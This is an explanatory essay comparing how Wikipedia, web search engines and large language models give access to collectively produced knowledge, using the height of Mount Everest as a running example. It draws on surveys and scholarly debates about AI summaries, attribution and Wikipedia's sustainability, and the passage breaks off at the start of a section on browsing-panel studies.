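# How large language models change access to collectively built knowledge, compared with Wikipedia and web search

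## Three routes to knowledge that others wrote

Wikipedia, web search engines and large language models (LLMs) are three ways to look up what other people have found out and written down. Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and correct. A search engine such as Google finds web pages that match a query and ranks them. Developers train an LLM to continue text, using very large amounts of it, and then train it further to answer requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known LLM product.

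For ordinary factual questions, Wikipedia, web search and LLMs all depend on the people who did the measuring, reporting and writing. They differ in how much of that work a user can see. A Wikipedia reader can find out which account added a sentence and which publication supports it. A search engine user gets links and chooses among them. Someone who asks an LLM gets a finished answer that the system composes from what others wrote, sometimes with links.

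"How high is Mount Everest?" is a good test question because it has a short official answer and a long history of disagreement. Nepal and China jointly announced the official height, 8,848.86 metres, on 8 December 2020. British surveyors had published 8,840 metres in 1856. The Survey of India raised the figure to 8,848 metres in the 1950s, and an American expedition with a GPS receiver got 8,850 metres in 1999. Chinese surveyors got 8,844.43 metres in 2005, but they measured to the top of the rock, while Nepal included the snow and ice above it. A full answer therefore gives the height, the date, who measured it, and whether they included the snow and ice.

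### On Wikipedia

Wikipedia's Mount Everest article gives the height in its opening paragraph, along with the year of the survey and the two countries that carried it out. Two footnotes follow, one to a National Geographic report from December 2020 and the other to a 2022 Live Science article on how the answer depends on what one measures. According to a separate note, the figure is for the snow cap, and the rock beneath reaches roughly 8,844 metres. A technical paper on the 2020 survey, published in a Chinese journal of geodesy, is first cited much further down, in a section on surveys that covers the rival measurements.

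The article also has a history page and a talk page. The history page lists every saved version with its time and the account that made the change, and readers can compare any two versions side by side. Editors use the talk page to argue, for instance over whether the snow height or the rock height should come first. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), who studied almost 25 years of editing on the English edition, also describe pages where editors write to one another, pages that hold the policies, and pages for arguing about the policies. Earlier research that they review found that better articles often had active talk pages. This is a correlation, and a popular subject may well attract both good writers and arguments.

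Wikipedia has footnotes because its verifiability policy requires them. Under the policy's April 2024 wording, editors may add only what a reliable publication has already stated, even when they are sure that something is true. Every quotation needs an inline citation, meaning a footnote at the claim itself, and so does anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Whoever adds or restores the material must supply a source that directly supports it. Other editors may delete an unsupported sentence, or leave it in place and mark it "citation needed". If they check a footnote and find that the source does not support the sentence, they can mark that too.

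When reliable sources conflict, the policy also requires editors to present the various positions in proportion to their prominence and name who holds each one. For Everest, that means attributing China's rock height to China instead of averaging it with the other figures or dropping it.

An older version of the policy summed up the standard as "verifiability, not truth". Wikipedia lets readers check a claim, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* recounts how P. D. Magnus, a philosopher of science, tested how often errors get caught. In 2008 he arranged for 36 factual errors to go into articles about prominent historical philosophers. Editors removed more than a third of them within 48 hours, and the proportion held when he repeated the experiment in 2023. That is a good result for a volunteer project, but most of the errors were still there after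 two days. Magnus then removed them himself, so the experiment could not show how long they would have lasted.

Wikipedia readers can also miss who wrote a claim, whether it is disputed and when it was written. The history page shows which account made an edit, often under a pseudonym, but not whether its owner knows any geodesy. The policy accepts sources behind a paywall or in a distant archive, so some readers may be unable to check a footnote. Someone who reads only the number in the summary box will miss the argument about rock. Pages can also become outdated. When the ecologist Ian Ramjohn first edited Wikipedia in 2004, its information on the government of Trinidad and Tobago, his home country, was ten years out of date.

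### Through a search engine

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a question. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download copies. The engine then builds an index that, like the index of a book, records the pages on which each word or phrase occurs. When someone enters a query, the engine looks up matching pages and ranks them by estimated relevance. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treated a link from one page to another as a recommendation, and gave more weight to recommendations from pages that many others recommended. Google now combines many signals to rank pages and does not publish the full formula.

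The user then sees a list of entries, each with a title, a link and a short extract. Advertisers pay for some entries, and a click on an unpaid one is called an organic click.

A search for Everest's height turns up pages that overlap but differ in their details. A post on Alan Arnette's climbing site, *new height for everest* (2020), was published on the day of the joint announcement. It lists the earlier surveys and notes for several of them whether the surveyors measured snow or rock. EarthDate, an earth-science programme, covers much of the same history but adds that Nepal rejected the 1999 figure because it did not accept the new methods, and did not accept the 2005 Chinese figure either, possibly because of the difference between rock and snow. Arnette's site credits the 1999 survey to an American expedition under Bradford Washburn, while EarthDate credits it to the National Geographic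 Society.

Someone who reads both pages learns more than either offers alone, but has to weigh one against the other, which Wikipedia's editors are supposed to do for their readers. A search user sees the disagreement only by opening more than one link. Opening a link preserves authorship and date, because the reader sees the page as its author published it. These details are more likely to be lost on the results page, where an extract may show a height without showing when it was written. Since 8,848 metres was the official figure from 1955 until 2020, the web still holds many pages that were correct when written.

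### From a language model

An LLM can answer in two quite different ways, and the chat window may look much the same in both cases.

In the simpler case, the answer comes from pretraining alone, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the whole body of text.

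Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences that begin "The height of Everest in metres is". Seventy continue with 8,848, twenty with 8,848.86 and ten with 8,850. If the model has nothing else to go on, its average prediction loss is lowest when it gives those continuations probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The user normally sees one number drawn from these probabilities. The parameters have no entry for the surveyors who measured the mountain or the pages that reported their work, so the model has nothing to look up if the user asks where the number came from. It can still produce a reference on request, but it generates the reference in the same way as the number, so the publication may not exist.

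Real models do better than this sketch suggests. Later training steers them towards answers that human raters or automatic checks accept. The surrounding words also shift the probabilities, so a question about the rock height tends to produce the rock height. A current model will almost certainly get Everest right, because so many pages repeat the 2020 figure. Errors are more likely for facts that few pages cover or that changed recently. Pretraining also stops at some date, and without further help the model has no information about anything later. A good model can explain the dispute over snow, but a user who has never heard of it is unlikely to ask.

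The other case uses retrieval, in which the system fetches pages when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from.

1. The system decides whether the question calls for a search and, if so, writes one or more queries.
2. A search index returns candidate pages, already ranked.
3. The system fetches some of them and selects passages.
4. It places the passages in the model's input, next to the user's question.
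5. The model composes an answer from that input, token by token, as before.
6. The system attaches links to some of the pages.

Retrieval restores much of what pretraining discards, since the model now has actual pages with authors, but that information can be lost again at almost every step. If the model searches for "official height of Everest", as though there were only one, pages about the dispute may never come up. A passage taken from the middle of a page can arrive without the byline and date at the top. When writing the answer, the model may merge Arnette's list with EarthDate's account into a sentence that neither wrote, and it can easily leave out the word "snow". It may also mix in something from pretraining, so that a link appears beside a claim that the linked page does not contain.

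An answer is grounded if the pages it cites support what it says. The attribution gap is the number of relevant pages a system read for an answer minus the number it cited. If a system reads eight relevant pages about Everest and cites three, its answer can be grounded, but the attribution gap is still five. Audits have found both ungrounded answers and attribution gaps.

Users can fix a mistaken sentence on Wikipedia, but they cannot correct an AI summary in the same way, and AI-generated text has no public edit history, according to Scientific American. They can press a feedback button or tell the chatbot that it is wrong, which may improve the reply in that conversation, but the next person to ask will not see the correction.

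### Answers on the results page

Search engines already showed answers as well as links before LLMs. In May 2012 Google introduced its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things that drew partly on Wikipedia, and began to show some of those facts in panels on the results page. The database held 18 billion facts within seven months. By the middle of 2016 Google reported 70 billion facts and said it used them to answer roughly a third of the 100 billion searches it handled each month. By 2014 search engines also widely used featured snippets, passages that the engine copies word for word from a high-ranking page and displays as the answer.

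Both features made it easier to stop at the results page without clicking a result, which is called a zero-click search. Wikipedia's supporters worried about such searches long before ChatGPT. When Wikipedia's page views fell in 2013, the media scholar Clay Shirky suspected that the Knowledge Graph had caused much of the drop, while Wikipedia's managers thought it might be a counting error.

LLMs changed what text could appear in the box. Microsoft's Bing began to offer composed, conversational answers in early 2023. Google followed with AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that usually stand above the ordinary links. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, the summaries became a default feature for users in the United States in May 2024. Google extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025, although people in the European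 Union began to get them by default only that year. Google shows them for only some queries and has kept changing the rules for when they appear. Because Google handles about 90 percent of the world's searches, many people began to read LLM answers without choosing to use a chatbot.

In 2025 Google added AI Mode, a separate conversational part of its search engine. It replaces the ranked list with a written answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions. The system splits a question into several searches, runs them at the same time and writes a single reply.

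Featured snippets and AI Overviews both put an answer above the links, but an Overview is harder to check. A snippet quotes what someone wrote and links to the page it came from, so a reader who doubts it has one page to check. An Overview is new wording that draws on several pages and links to a limited set of them, so the reader first has to work out which linked page, if any, a given statement came from. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the commercial side of this change, in which search engines that used to direct users to publishers can now meet part of the demand for information before anyone visits the source.

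### How Wikipedia keeps going

All of these routes draw on Wikipedia more often than a user might guess, so its upkeep matters even to people who never visit it. As of November 2026, Wikipedia had over 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, including more than 7 million in English. Each month, more than 2 billion devices accessed the site and editors made about 15 million changes. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that runs the site, reported nearly 15 billion page views a month around January 2026, which would come to about 180 billion a year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use the more cautious figure of over 130 billion a year.

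Volunteers write the articles without pay from the Foundation. Automated programs called bots help by repairing formatting, undoing vandalism and sometimes creating text. Reeves and colleagues cite an estimate that bots make about 15 percent of all contributions. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper found that half of all articles show no long-term improvement in quality. The Foundation pays for servers and staff mainly with readers' donations, and the site carries no advertising.

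Wikipedia gets both its labour and its money largely from people who first came to read. In this reader-contributor loop, some readers become editors or donors, their contributions improve the encyclopedia, and a better encyclopedia attracts more readers. Ramjohn, for example, came across the outdated page on Trinidad and Tobago, corrected it in minutes and, as he told Scientific American, "got hooked pretty much right away". He then wrote about Trinidadian history, figs and palms, and later took a job with Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps teachers assign Wikipedia editing to their students.

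The loop needs visitors, and industry estimates suggest that 70 to 80 percent of Wikipedia's traffic comes from unpaid search results. A change to Google's results page can therefore affect how many people see an "edit" button. Somebody who read an AI summary of that page in 2004 would have received the same outdated information, with no obvious way to correct it. Ramjohn now calls LLMs "an existential threat to Wikipedia", and the Foundation has reported a fall in human readership. The loop is plausible, but one man's story is not enough to show how strong it is. Researchers would need to measure how much of the fall is due to AI and whether fewer readers lead to fewer editors.

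Most of Wikipedia's text is under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell it if they credit it and release adapted versions on the same terms. Copyright protects wording but not bare facts, so a company whose chatbot gives the height of Everest has no duty under the licence to credit Wikipedia, even if the number came from there. A long passage that stays close to an article's phrasing can require credit. Lawyers still dispute whether training a model on the text does.

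AI companies can get Wikipedia's text in several ways. Their crawlers can download its pages along with the rest of the web, including the many sites that copy from it. The Wikimedia Foundation reports that the bandwidth used to download images and other media has risen by roughly 50 percent since January 2024, and it attributes most of the increase to automated programs that collect material for AI training and related uses. The Foundation also publishes complete downloadable copies, called dumps, which researchers use as well. Companies that want large volumes in a convenient form can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise. According to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*, the service's first customers, in 2022, were Google and the Internet Archive, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have since signed up.

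Text used for pretraining ends up in a model's parameters without its source, while text retrieved for a live answer can keep its link. Wikipedia is among the sites that AI summaries cite most often. Techdirt argues that every AI company that trains on Wikipedia should pay for it out of self-interest, because their models need the encyclopedia to stay good. Such payments could make up for some lost donations but would not bring in new editors.

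Some of the models' output is returning to Wikipedia and the web, where the models learned much of what they know. In March 2026, after long and sometimes heated discussions, editors of the English Wikipedia decided to block LLM-written content. Wikipedia's verifiability policy already barred editors from citing Wikipedia itself, or publications that rely on it, because a claim could then end up supporting itself. That rule is now harder to apply. An editor updating the height of a lesser-known mountain may find the new figure on a dozen websites, and has to work out whether any of them got it from a survey or whether they all got it from a chatbot that had learned it from Wikipedia.

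## Arguments about what a language model does to collective knowledge

Scholars disagree about whether an LLM is best seen as a new way to reach knowledge that other people have produced. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans say that it is. They think the usual debate about whether large models are becoming intelligent agents starts from a mistake.

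### Models as a cultural and social technology

Their argument has five steps.

1. People depend on what other people have learned. Language, writing, print, libraries and internet search each changed how that learning passes from one person to another, so the authors call them cultural technologies.
2. People also depend on institutions such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, which reduce what millions of people know and want to something simple enough to act on. These are social technologies.
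3. Neither kind works without people who observe the world, revise their beliefs and come up with something new to pass on. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation."
4. A large model is a statistical model of text and images that people made and that the internet put into machine-readable form. It also relies on the people who rate its answers and write its prompts.
5. A large model therefore gives access to other people's work, as a library does, and also reorganises that work, as a market or a bureaucracy does.

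On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine. This describes what kind of thing a model is, and the authors treat its effects as a separate question. They cite Wikipedia as a genuinely new cultural technology whose effects may be limited.

Markets and bureaucracies give people access to knowledge by compressing it. Suppose a mine closes and the price of copper doubles. A builder on another continent can switch to plastic pipe without hearing about the mine. Farrell and colleagues take this account of prices from the economist Friedrich Hayek and extend it to election results and official statistics such as gross domestic product. They call these summaries lossy, meaning that each leaves things out and nobody can recover the missing details from it, just as the builder can't tell from the price that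 a mine closed.

Such losses can do serious harm. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to housing, where the financial crisis was building. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives an older example. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. This made trade easier, but it also let the owners of grain elevators mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the whole lot at a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organise against a scheme that looked merely technical.

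LLMs lose information partly because of how they handle new questions. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes an answer as a sample from p(text | prompt), the model's estimate of which text is likely to follow the prompt. Most prompts are new, so the model draws on passages that look different but that it treats as similar. This process, which statisticians call smoothing, lets a model answer a question that nobody has asked in quite those words, but it also erases some distinctions. If a model treats "height of Everest" and "rock height of Everest" as nearly the same context, the distinction between the height with snow and the height without it is lost before anyone has retrieved a page. Farrell and colleagues expect models to do worst on cases that are rare in the training text, which might also make what people read more alike.

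Some link remains between a model's answers and the people who wrote its training text. Researchers can use influence functions to estimate how much an answer would change if one training document counted for slightly more. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues found an efficient way to do this for large models. The method requires access to both the model and its training text, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

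Farrell and colleagues also point to a conflict over money between writers and distributors. The two need each other, but distributors profit when they get writing cheaply. In Farrell and colleagues' view, large models make this old conflict worse, because a few companies own systems that can process nearly everything at once. Editors, peer review and libel law eventually limited some of the harm from print, but only after people had worked for a long time to establish them.

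### Summarising, merging and adjudicating

According to Farrell and colleagues, library catalogues, internet search and Wikipedia "merely summarize", while large models do more. That description groups very different things. A catalogue card mostly tells a reader where to find a book, a search engine mostly points to pages, and Wikipedia's editors do much more than summarise. People who say that LLMs "synthesise" knowledge may mean any of three jobs.

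Summarising shortens one text. The claims still belong to its author, and a reader who doubts the summary can compare it with the original.

A language model can merge several texts into one account. For example, Alan Arnette's list of Everest surveys and EarthDate's explanation of Nepal's objections would be more useful combined in one paragraph. But nobody has written that paragraph before, and it could easily imply something that neither source supports.

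Adjudicating means deciding what to do when texts conflict. For example, Arnette's site and EarthDate credit the 1999 survey differently. A writer who uses both sources has to pick one version, report both, or find out whether both can be true.

Wikipedia's editors choose and combine sources in public. Their rule against original research forbids them to combine sources into a conclusion that none of the sources states. Even when they report a conflict between sources without resolving it, they have to judge which publications are reliable and how prominent each view should be. The talk and history pages record these decisions, so a reader who disagrees with one can find it and reopen it, though most readers probably never look at those pages.

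An LLM does the same jobs, but users cannot see it doing them. A model that answers from pretraining alone tends to give the most common version of a claim. In the earlier sketch, it gave 8,848 metres instead of 8,848.86 because more sentences contained that figure, and nobody had compared the surveys. With retrieval, the choice of pages and passages resolves part of any conflict between sources, and the model resolves the rest as it writes. A user can ask about the disagreement and will often get a fair account of it, but that account is new text and does not record how the model arrived at its first answer.

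A model's errors may also be harder to spot than a person's. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell describes research suggesting that people are fairly good at catching flaws in other people's arguments. Two other scholars he discusses worry that this skill won't transfer to a model's answers. A model generates likely responses, so its wrong answer may sound more plausible than a surprising truth.

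Unlike encyclopaedias and search engines, LLMs can combine sources on demand. Wikipedia's volunteers choose their subjects and write articles in one style for everybody. A model can draw on several sources to answer a question that has no article, and can rewrite the answer for a child or a surveyor.

### The case for answers and the case for lists

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers at Google wanted a system that could merge sources into an answer on demand. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argues that search engines leave too much work to users, who would like to ask an expert but get a ranked list to choose from. The paper calls this a significant cognitive burden. Databases such as Google's Knowledge Graph could answer directly, but only with isolated facts. The language models of 2021 wrote fluent prose but could not point to the documents behind it. The paper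 calls them dilettantes because they had learned how words go together but not which document a statement came from.

"Rethinking Search" proposed training a model on document identifiers as well as words, so that it could produce a passage, a reference or both. This single model would replace the search index, finding and ranking documents as well as writing answers. The paper acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to train such a model efficiently, add new documents to it, or handle a growing number of identifiers.

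"Rethinking Search" uses the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns a set of relevant pages, and a language model on its own returns a confidently worded paragraph with no sources. The paper calls for a single answer that sets out the evidence on both sides and supports each claim with a reference, as a well-made Wikipedia entry does. It also says a good answer should draw on authoritative sources, show where its information comes from, guard against bias, cover a range of views and use language the reader understands, translated if necessary.

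Systems such as AI Overviews kept the search index and added a language model that works from its results. Metzler and colleagues had considered a related shortcut, in which an ordinary language model writes the text and a separate process adds citations. They warned that the citations might not match the text, and audits of AI answers have since found many such mismatches.

*Situating Search* (2022), by Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington, responded to this proposal and to two Google announcements from 2021. Shah and Bender expected such systems to make things up, but they objected mainly to the goal. People search to look up facts, but also to find their way around an unfamiliar subject, compare options, or work out what to ask. Shah and Bender use an existing scheme that divides searches in two along each of four dimensions, such as whether someone wants a known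 item or is scanning to see what there is. That gives 16 kinds of search, and they argue that a good search system should support all of them.

One of their examples is a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant websites belong to state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory businesses. A language model's answer might draw on any mixture of these. A tenant who sees the whole range of websites can begin to work out what kinds of organizations are involved.

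Another example is someone in the United States who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse and doesn't know that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. A search results page shows the names of various hospitals and insurers beside the links, so the person may notice that the number differs between them. Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to give one number without mentioning this.

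Some of their arguments are out of date. They wrote that no reasoning is involved when a language model gets arithmetic right, and that a chatbot could replace a human specialist on the nurse question only after "science-fiction level advances in technology". A current chatbot can ask which insurer the person has. They also saw no evidence that users had asked for answer machines. So many people now use chatbots that the demand is clear, but popularity doesn't show whether people learn as much from a chatbot as from a list of search results, which experiments have tested directly.

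The eviction example has held up better because it applies even to a very capable model. When such a model recommends three organisations, it still leaves others out, and the tenant can't see which ones or why.

Lists have drawbacks too. Opening six pages takes time, and a user who opens only the top result sees no more of the range than someone who reads a summary. Ranking also involves hidden choices, and few people see the pages that Google places far down the list. Shah and Bender concede much of this. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls" returned pages of links to pornography, and they accept that users can mistake such results for a picture of how the world is. One of their examples of a misleadingly final answer is a text snippet from ordinary Google search, which in 2021 answered a question about the ugliest language in India by naming Kannada, a language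 that about 40 million people speak.

They reply that a list of search results still gives the user something to question. It shows several publishers under their own names, and a curious reader may wonder what is missing. This seems right as far as it goes. A search engine hides its criteria but shows some of the competing sources, while an answer composed by a language model can hide both.

Wikipedia complicates Shah and Bender's argument. A Wikipedia article is also a finished answer that spares readers the work of comparing sources, so if merging sources were harmful in itself, they would have to object to encyclopaedias too. Much of their criticism does not apply to Wikipedia articles, because these have footnotes and a public record of arguments. On disputed subjects, Shah and Bender say readers need to know how widely each view is supported and by what kinds of documents, beyond the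 fact that opinions differ. Wikipedia's policy requires something close to this of editors. An answer system could also provide it, and Metzler and colleagues wanted theirs to show where information came from whenever possible. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether companies will build such systems and whether anyone will read the extra detail. Neither paper can settle these questions, because both argue from examples.

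### What the proofs of 2026 change

The arguments so far assume that knowledge comes from people and that a model passes it on, however imperfectly. In 2026 this stopped being true of mathematics. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant field. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. In another case Quanta covered, AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

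On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find a solution even slightly better than a standard approximation method guarantees. Roughly, this means that no efficient algorithm can do it unless efficient algorithms also exist for a vast range of problems that most experts believe have none. The proof comes with a version verified by the proof checker Lean. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that OpenAI's proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics, with many unclear parts and a lot of name-dropping of earlier research.

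LLMs cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written, so the new proofs they produce are a serious problem for the bluntest version of the cultural-technology view. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that LLMs are not reasoning systems, and compared worries about runaway AI to nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. In a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi said that generative AI "is not original, creative, problem-solving intelligence", which is now false as a description of what current systems can do.

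Shalizi has a partial defence. The same talk describes models as producing new text from formulas they have learned, and he never claimed that they only repeat their training text. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared forms. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people use but could never have invented. A defender could say that the new proofs combine stored techniques and so draw on intellect alone. But human mathematicians also work largely by combining known techniques, and the economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the talk with approval, added that much "original" human thinking is of this kind. If combining known techniques can prove the Unique Games Conjecture, then the fact that a model works this way doesn't show that it is imitating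 rather than discovering.

Shalizi's account of training deals mainly with pretraining. Later training can reward answers that pass a check, which can push the model away from what people usually write. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that training can aim at a different distribution, and calls the possibilities huge.

Gopnik's version of the argument is harder to refute with mathematical proofs. As Farrell summarises it, she and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argue that models are worse than children at discovering new causes and effects, because children experiment while models learn from text and get no direct feedback from the physical world. This handicap matters least in mathematics, where a proof checker can supply the feedback and no measurements are needed. Evidence against Gopnik's claim would have to come from sciences that depend on observation.

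In *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby rejects the premise that culture gets its value from contact with the world. The book argues that language is a system whose most important properties don't depend on what it describes, and that LLMs really do generate culture. On this view, there was never a sharp line between transmitting knowledge and discovering it, so the proofs are less surprising. The view is less helpful with the height of Everest, because that number has to match the actual mountain.

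In the original paper, Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day find things out for itself. But they also wrote that large models were no more like agents than card catalogues were, and that scaling would not change this. Those claims are much less convincing now. Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay concentrates on social institutions and sets aside scientific uses of AI, such as protein folding. This is a fair choice of subject, but it leaves out the hardest cases.

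The thesis needs only a small change: a large model gives people access to what others have recorded, loses some of it in reorganising it, and sometimes adds something new. The claim about access still holds because it never depended on models being unable to discover anything. Reasoning alone cannot establish the height of Everest, which Nepal and China established by sending surveyors to measure it. Nor can it establish who currently governs Trinidad and Tobago, or which charities in a city help tenants. Better reasoning should even make models better at handling such facts, for instance by distinguishing 8,844 and 8,849 metres as measurements of different things.

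The two kinds of knowledge also differ in how people can check them. Anyone can run a formal proof through the proof checker Lean without knowing who or what wrote it. But to check the height of a mountain, a reader has to know who measured it, when and how. Credit and sources therefore matter most for facts that a model cannot work out for itself.

Even in mathematics, people have to work to turn a model's result into shared understanding. Human mathematicians substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, others needed only a week to adapt its core technique and disprove another major conjecture. The October proofs were harder to understand. The day after their release, Aaronson reported that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. Researchers can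 cite a checked theorem immediately, but somebody has to work out why it is true before they can reuse its method.

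## Usage data and surveys on the move from search to chatbots

How much these arguments matter in practice depends on how many people now read AI-written answers instead of lists of links. Many people have started using chatbots, but there is much less evidence that they have stopped using web search. In the United States, more people read AI answers on a search results page than go to a chatbot for information.

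### Who asks chatbots for information

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49 percent use chatbots and about a quarter use one every day. Searching for information is the most common use, at 42 percent of all adults. About half of adults under 50 use a chatbot this way, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 to 64 and 20 percent of those 65 and over. Sixty percent of adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 percent aren't sure whether they do.

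In August 2024, 33 percent of adults told Pew they had used a chatbot. Pew asked at the time whether people had ever used one, and now asks whether they ever do. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes to the old question but might well say no to the new one, so the real growth is probably larger than the measured 16 points.

The 42 percent figure also does not measure how often people use chatbots to search for information. Pew Research Center (2026) asked chatbot users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", and listed searching for information as one option, so someone who did this once would give the same answer as someone who does it all day. Pew did not ask what respondents would otherwise have used.

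Far fewer people get news from chatbots, and the measured share depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the February survey, 13 percent of adults said they use chatbots to get news. Six months earlier, 25 percent said they did so at least rarely (2 percent often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely), according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Use almost certainly didn't halve in six months. People who rarely do something often say no when the only choices are yes and no. When Pew asked in 2025 where people turn first for breaking news, 1 percent named chatbots and 28 percent named search engines, as Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reported.

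The widest international survey comes from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, which questioned 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories for its 2026 Digital News Report. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 percent, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Weekly use is 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Only 1 percent of respondents call AI their main source of news. The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Use did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The respondents belong to online panels, so the survey misses people who are seldom online, and its figures are probably too high as a result.

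### Trust and checking, as people report them

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20 percent of respondents trust news from chatbots, while 37 percent trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44 percent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. The Reuters Institute takes this to mean that users think chatbots perform reasonably well. More trusting people may also be more likely to start using chatbots, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. Pew's survey gives some support to the second, since 45 percent of non-users named distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them. Lack of interest was a more common reason, at 60 percent.

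In the Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of chatbot users said chatbots make them better informed, and 10 percent said chatbots make them less informed. But people are poor judges of this, because someone who believes a wrong answer also feels informed.

In a Reuters Institute survey, 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original story, compared with 44 percent for search engines and 36 percent for social media. Among all respondents, only 4 percent regularly click through from chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search. Few people use chatbots for news, so even a fairly high rate of clicking among them sends publishers few readers.

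Chatbot users who click links are less likely than search users to want more detail (51 percent compared with 59 percent) and more likely to want to verify the story or find out about its source. But people tend to overstate careful habits, as the Reuters Institute itself warns. The institute also classes 38 percent of these chatbot users as "news lovers", compared with 22 percent of everyone surveyed, so they may check more than most people wherever they read.

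The earlier *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), a survey of six countries, also covered AI answers in search engines. Weekly use of generative AI had almost doubled in a year, from 18 to 34 percent, and information seeking had overtaken making text and images as the main purpose. Many respondents told the Reuters Institute they verify AI search answers, especially on health and politics.

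### What people ask chatbots

Conversation logs don't depend on users' memories. The best-known study is from 2025, by Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues, a team from OpenAI working with a Harvard economist. They sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and sorted them by topic. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, practical guidance made up 28.3 percent, writing 28.1 percent and seeking information 21.3 percent.

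Later figures look similar. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the same three uses led in 2026, although making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8 percent of messages after a new image tool came out in April. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that 20.2 percent of Australian conversations were for seeking information. Its data come from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share, and these users may not be typical.

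A fifth is probably too low an estimate of the share of chatbot use that could replace a search. Someone who asks for practical guidance on pruning a fig tree might otherwise have typed the question into Google. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, recorded the browsers of 308 Americans and classed a much higher share of their chatbot conversations, 66.7 percent, as informational. Their category is broader, since people asked for explanations in about 60 percent of these conversations and for summaries in 24 percent. Plain factual questions, such as the height of Everest, made up only 4.3 percent of the informational conversations, or about 3 percent of all conversations.

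These finer divisions are not very reliable, because Gholami and colleagues assigned them by keyword. The researchers also count summarising as informational in their results, although they told the classifying model to treat it as creative work. The safest conclusion is that people ask chatbots to explain things far more often than to look up a single fact.

The results also depend on who is in the sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal matters made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations, with health and wellness prominent in all four countries. OpenAI leaves out business accounts and its coding tool Codex, which probably makes work look rarer than it is. Researchers also cannot tell from chatbot logs what a person did next, or whether they searched the web for the same thing.

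### What happens to searching after people adopt a chatbot

Browsing panels can show whether people move from search to chatbots, because they record the same person's visits to chatbots, search engines and other websites. Two research teams have used the American panel run by the company Comscore, and their findings seem at first to disagree. One found that people search less after they start using a chatbot, and the other found that they search a little more and visit more websites.

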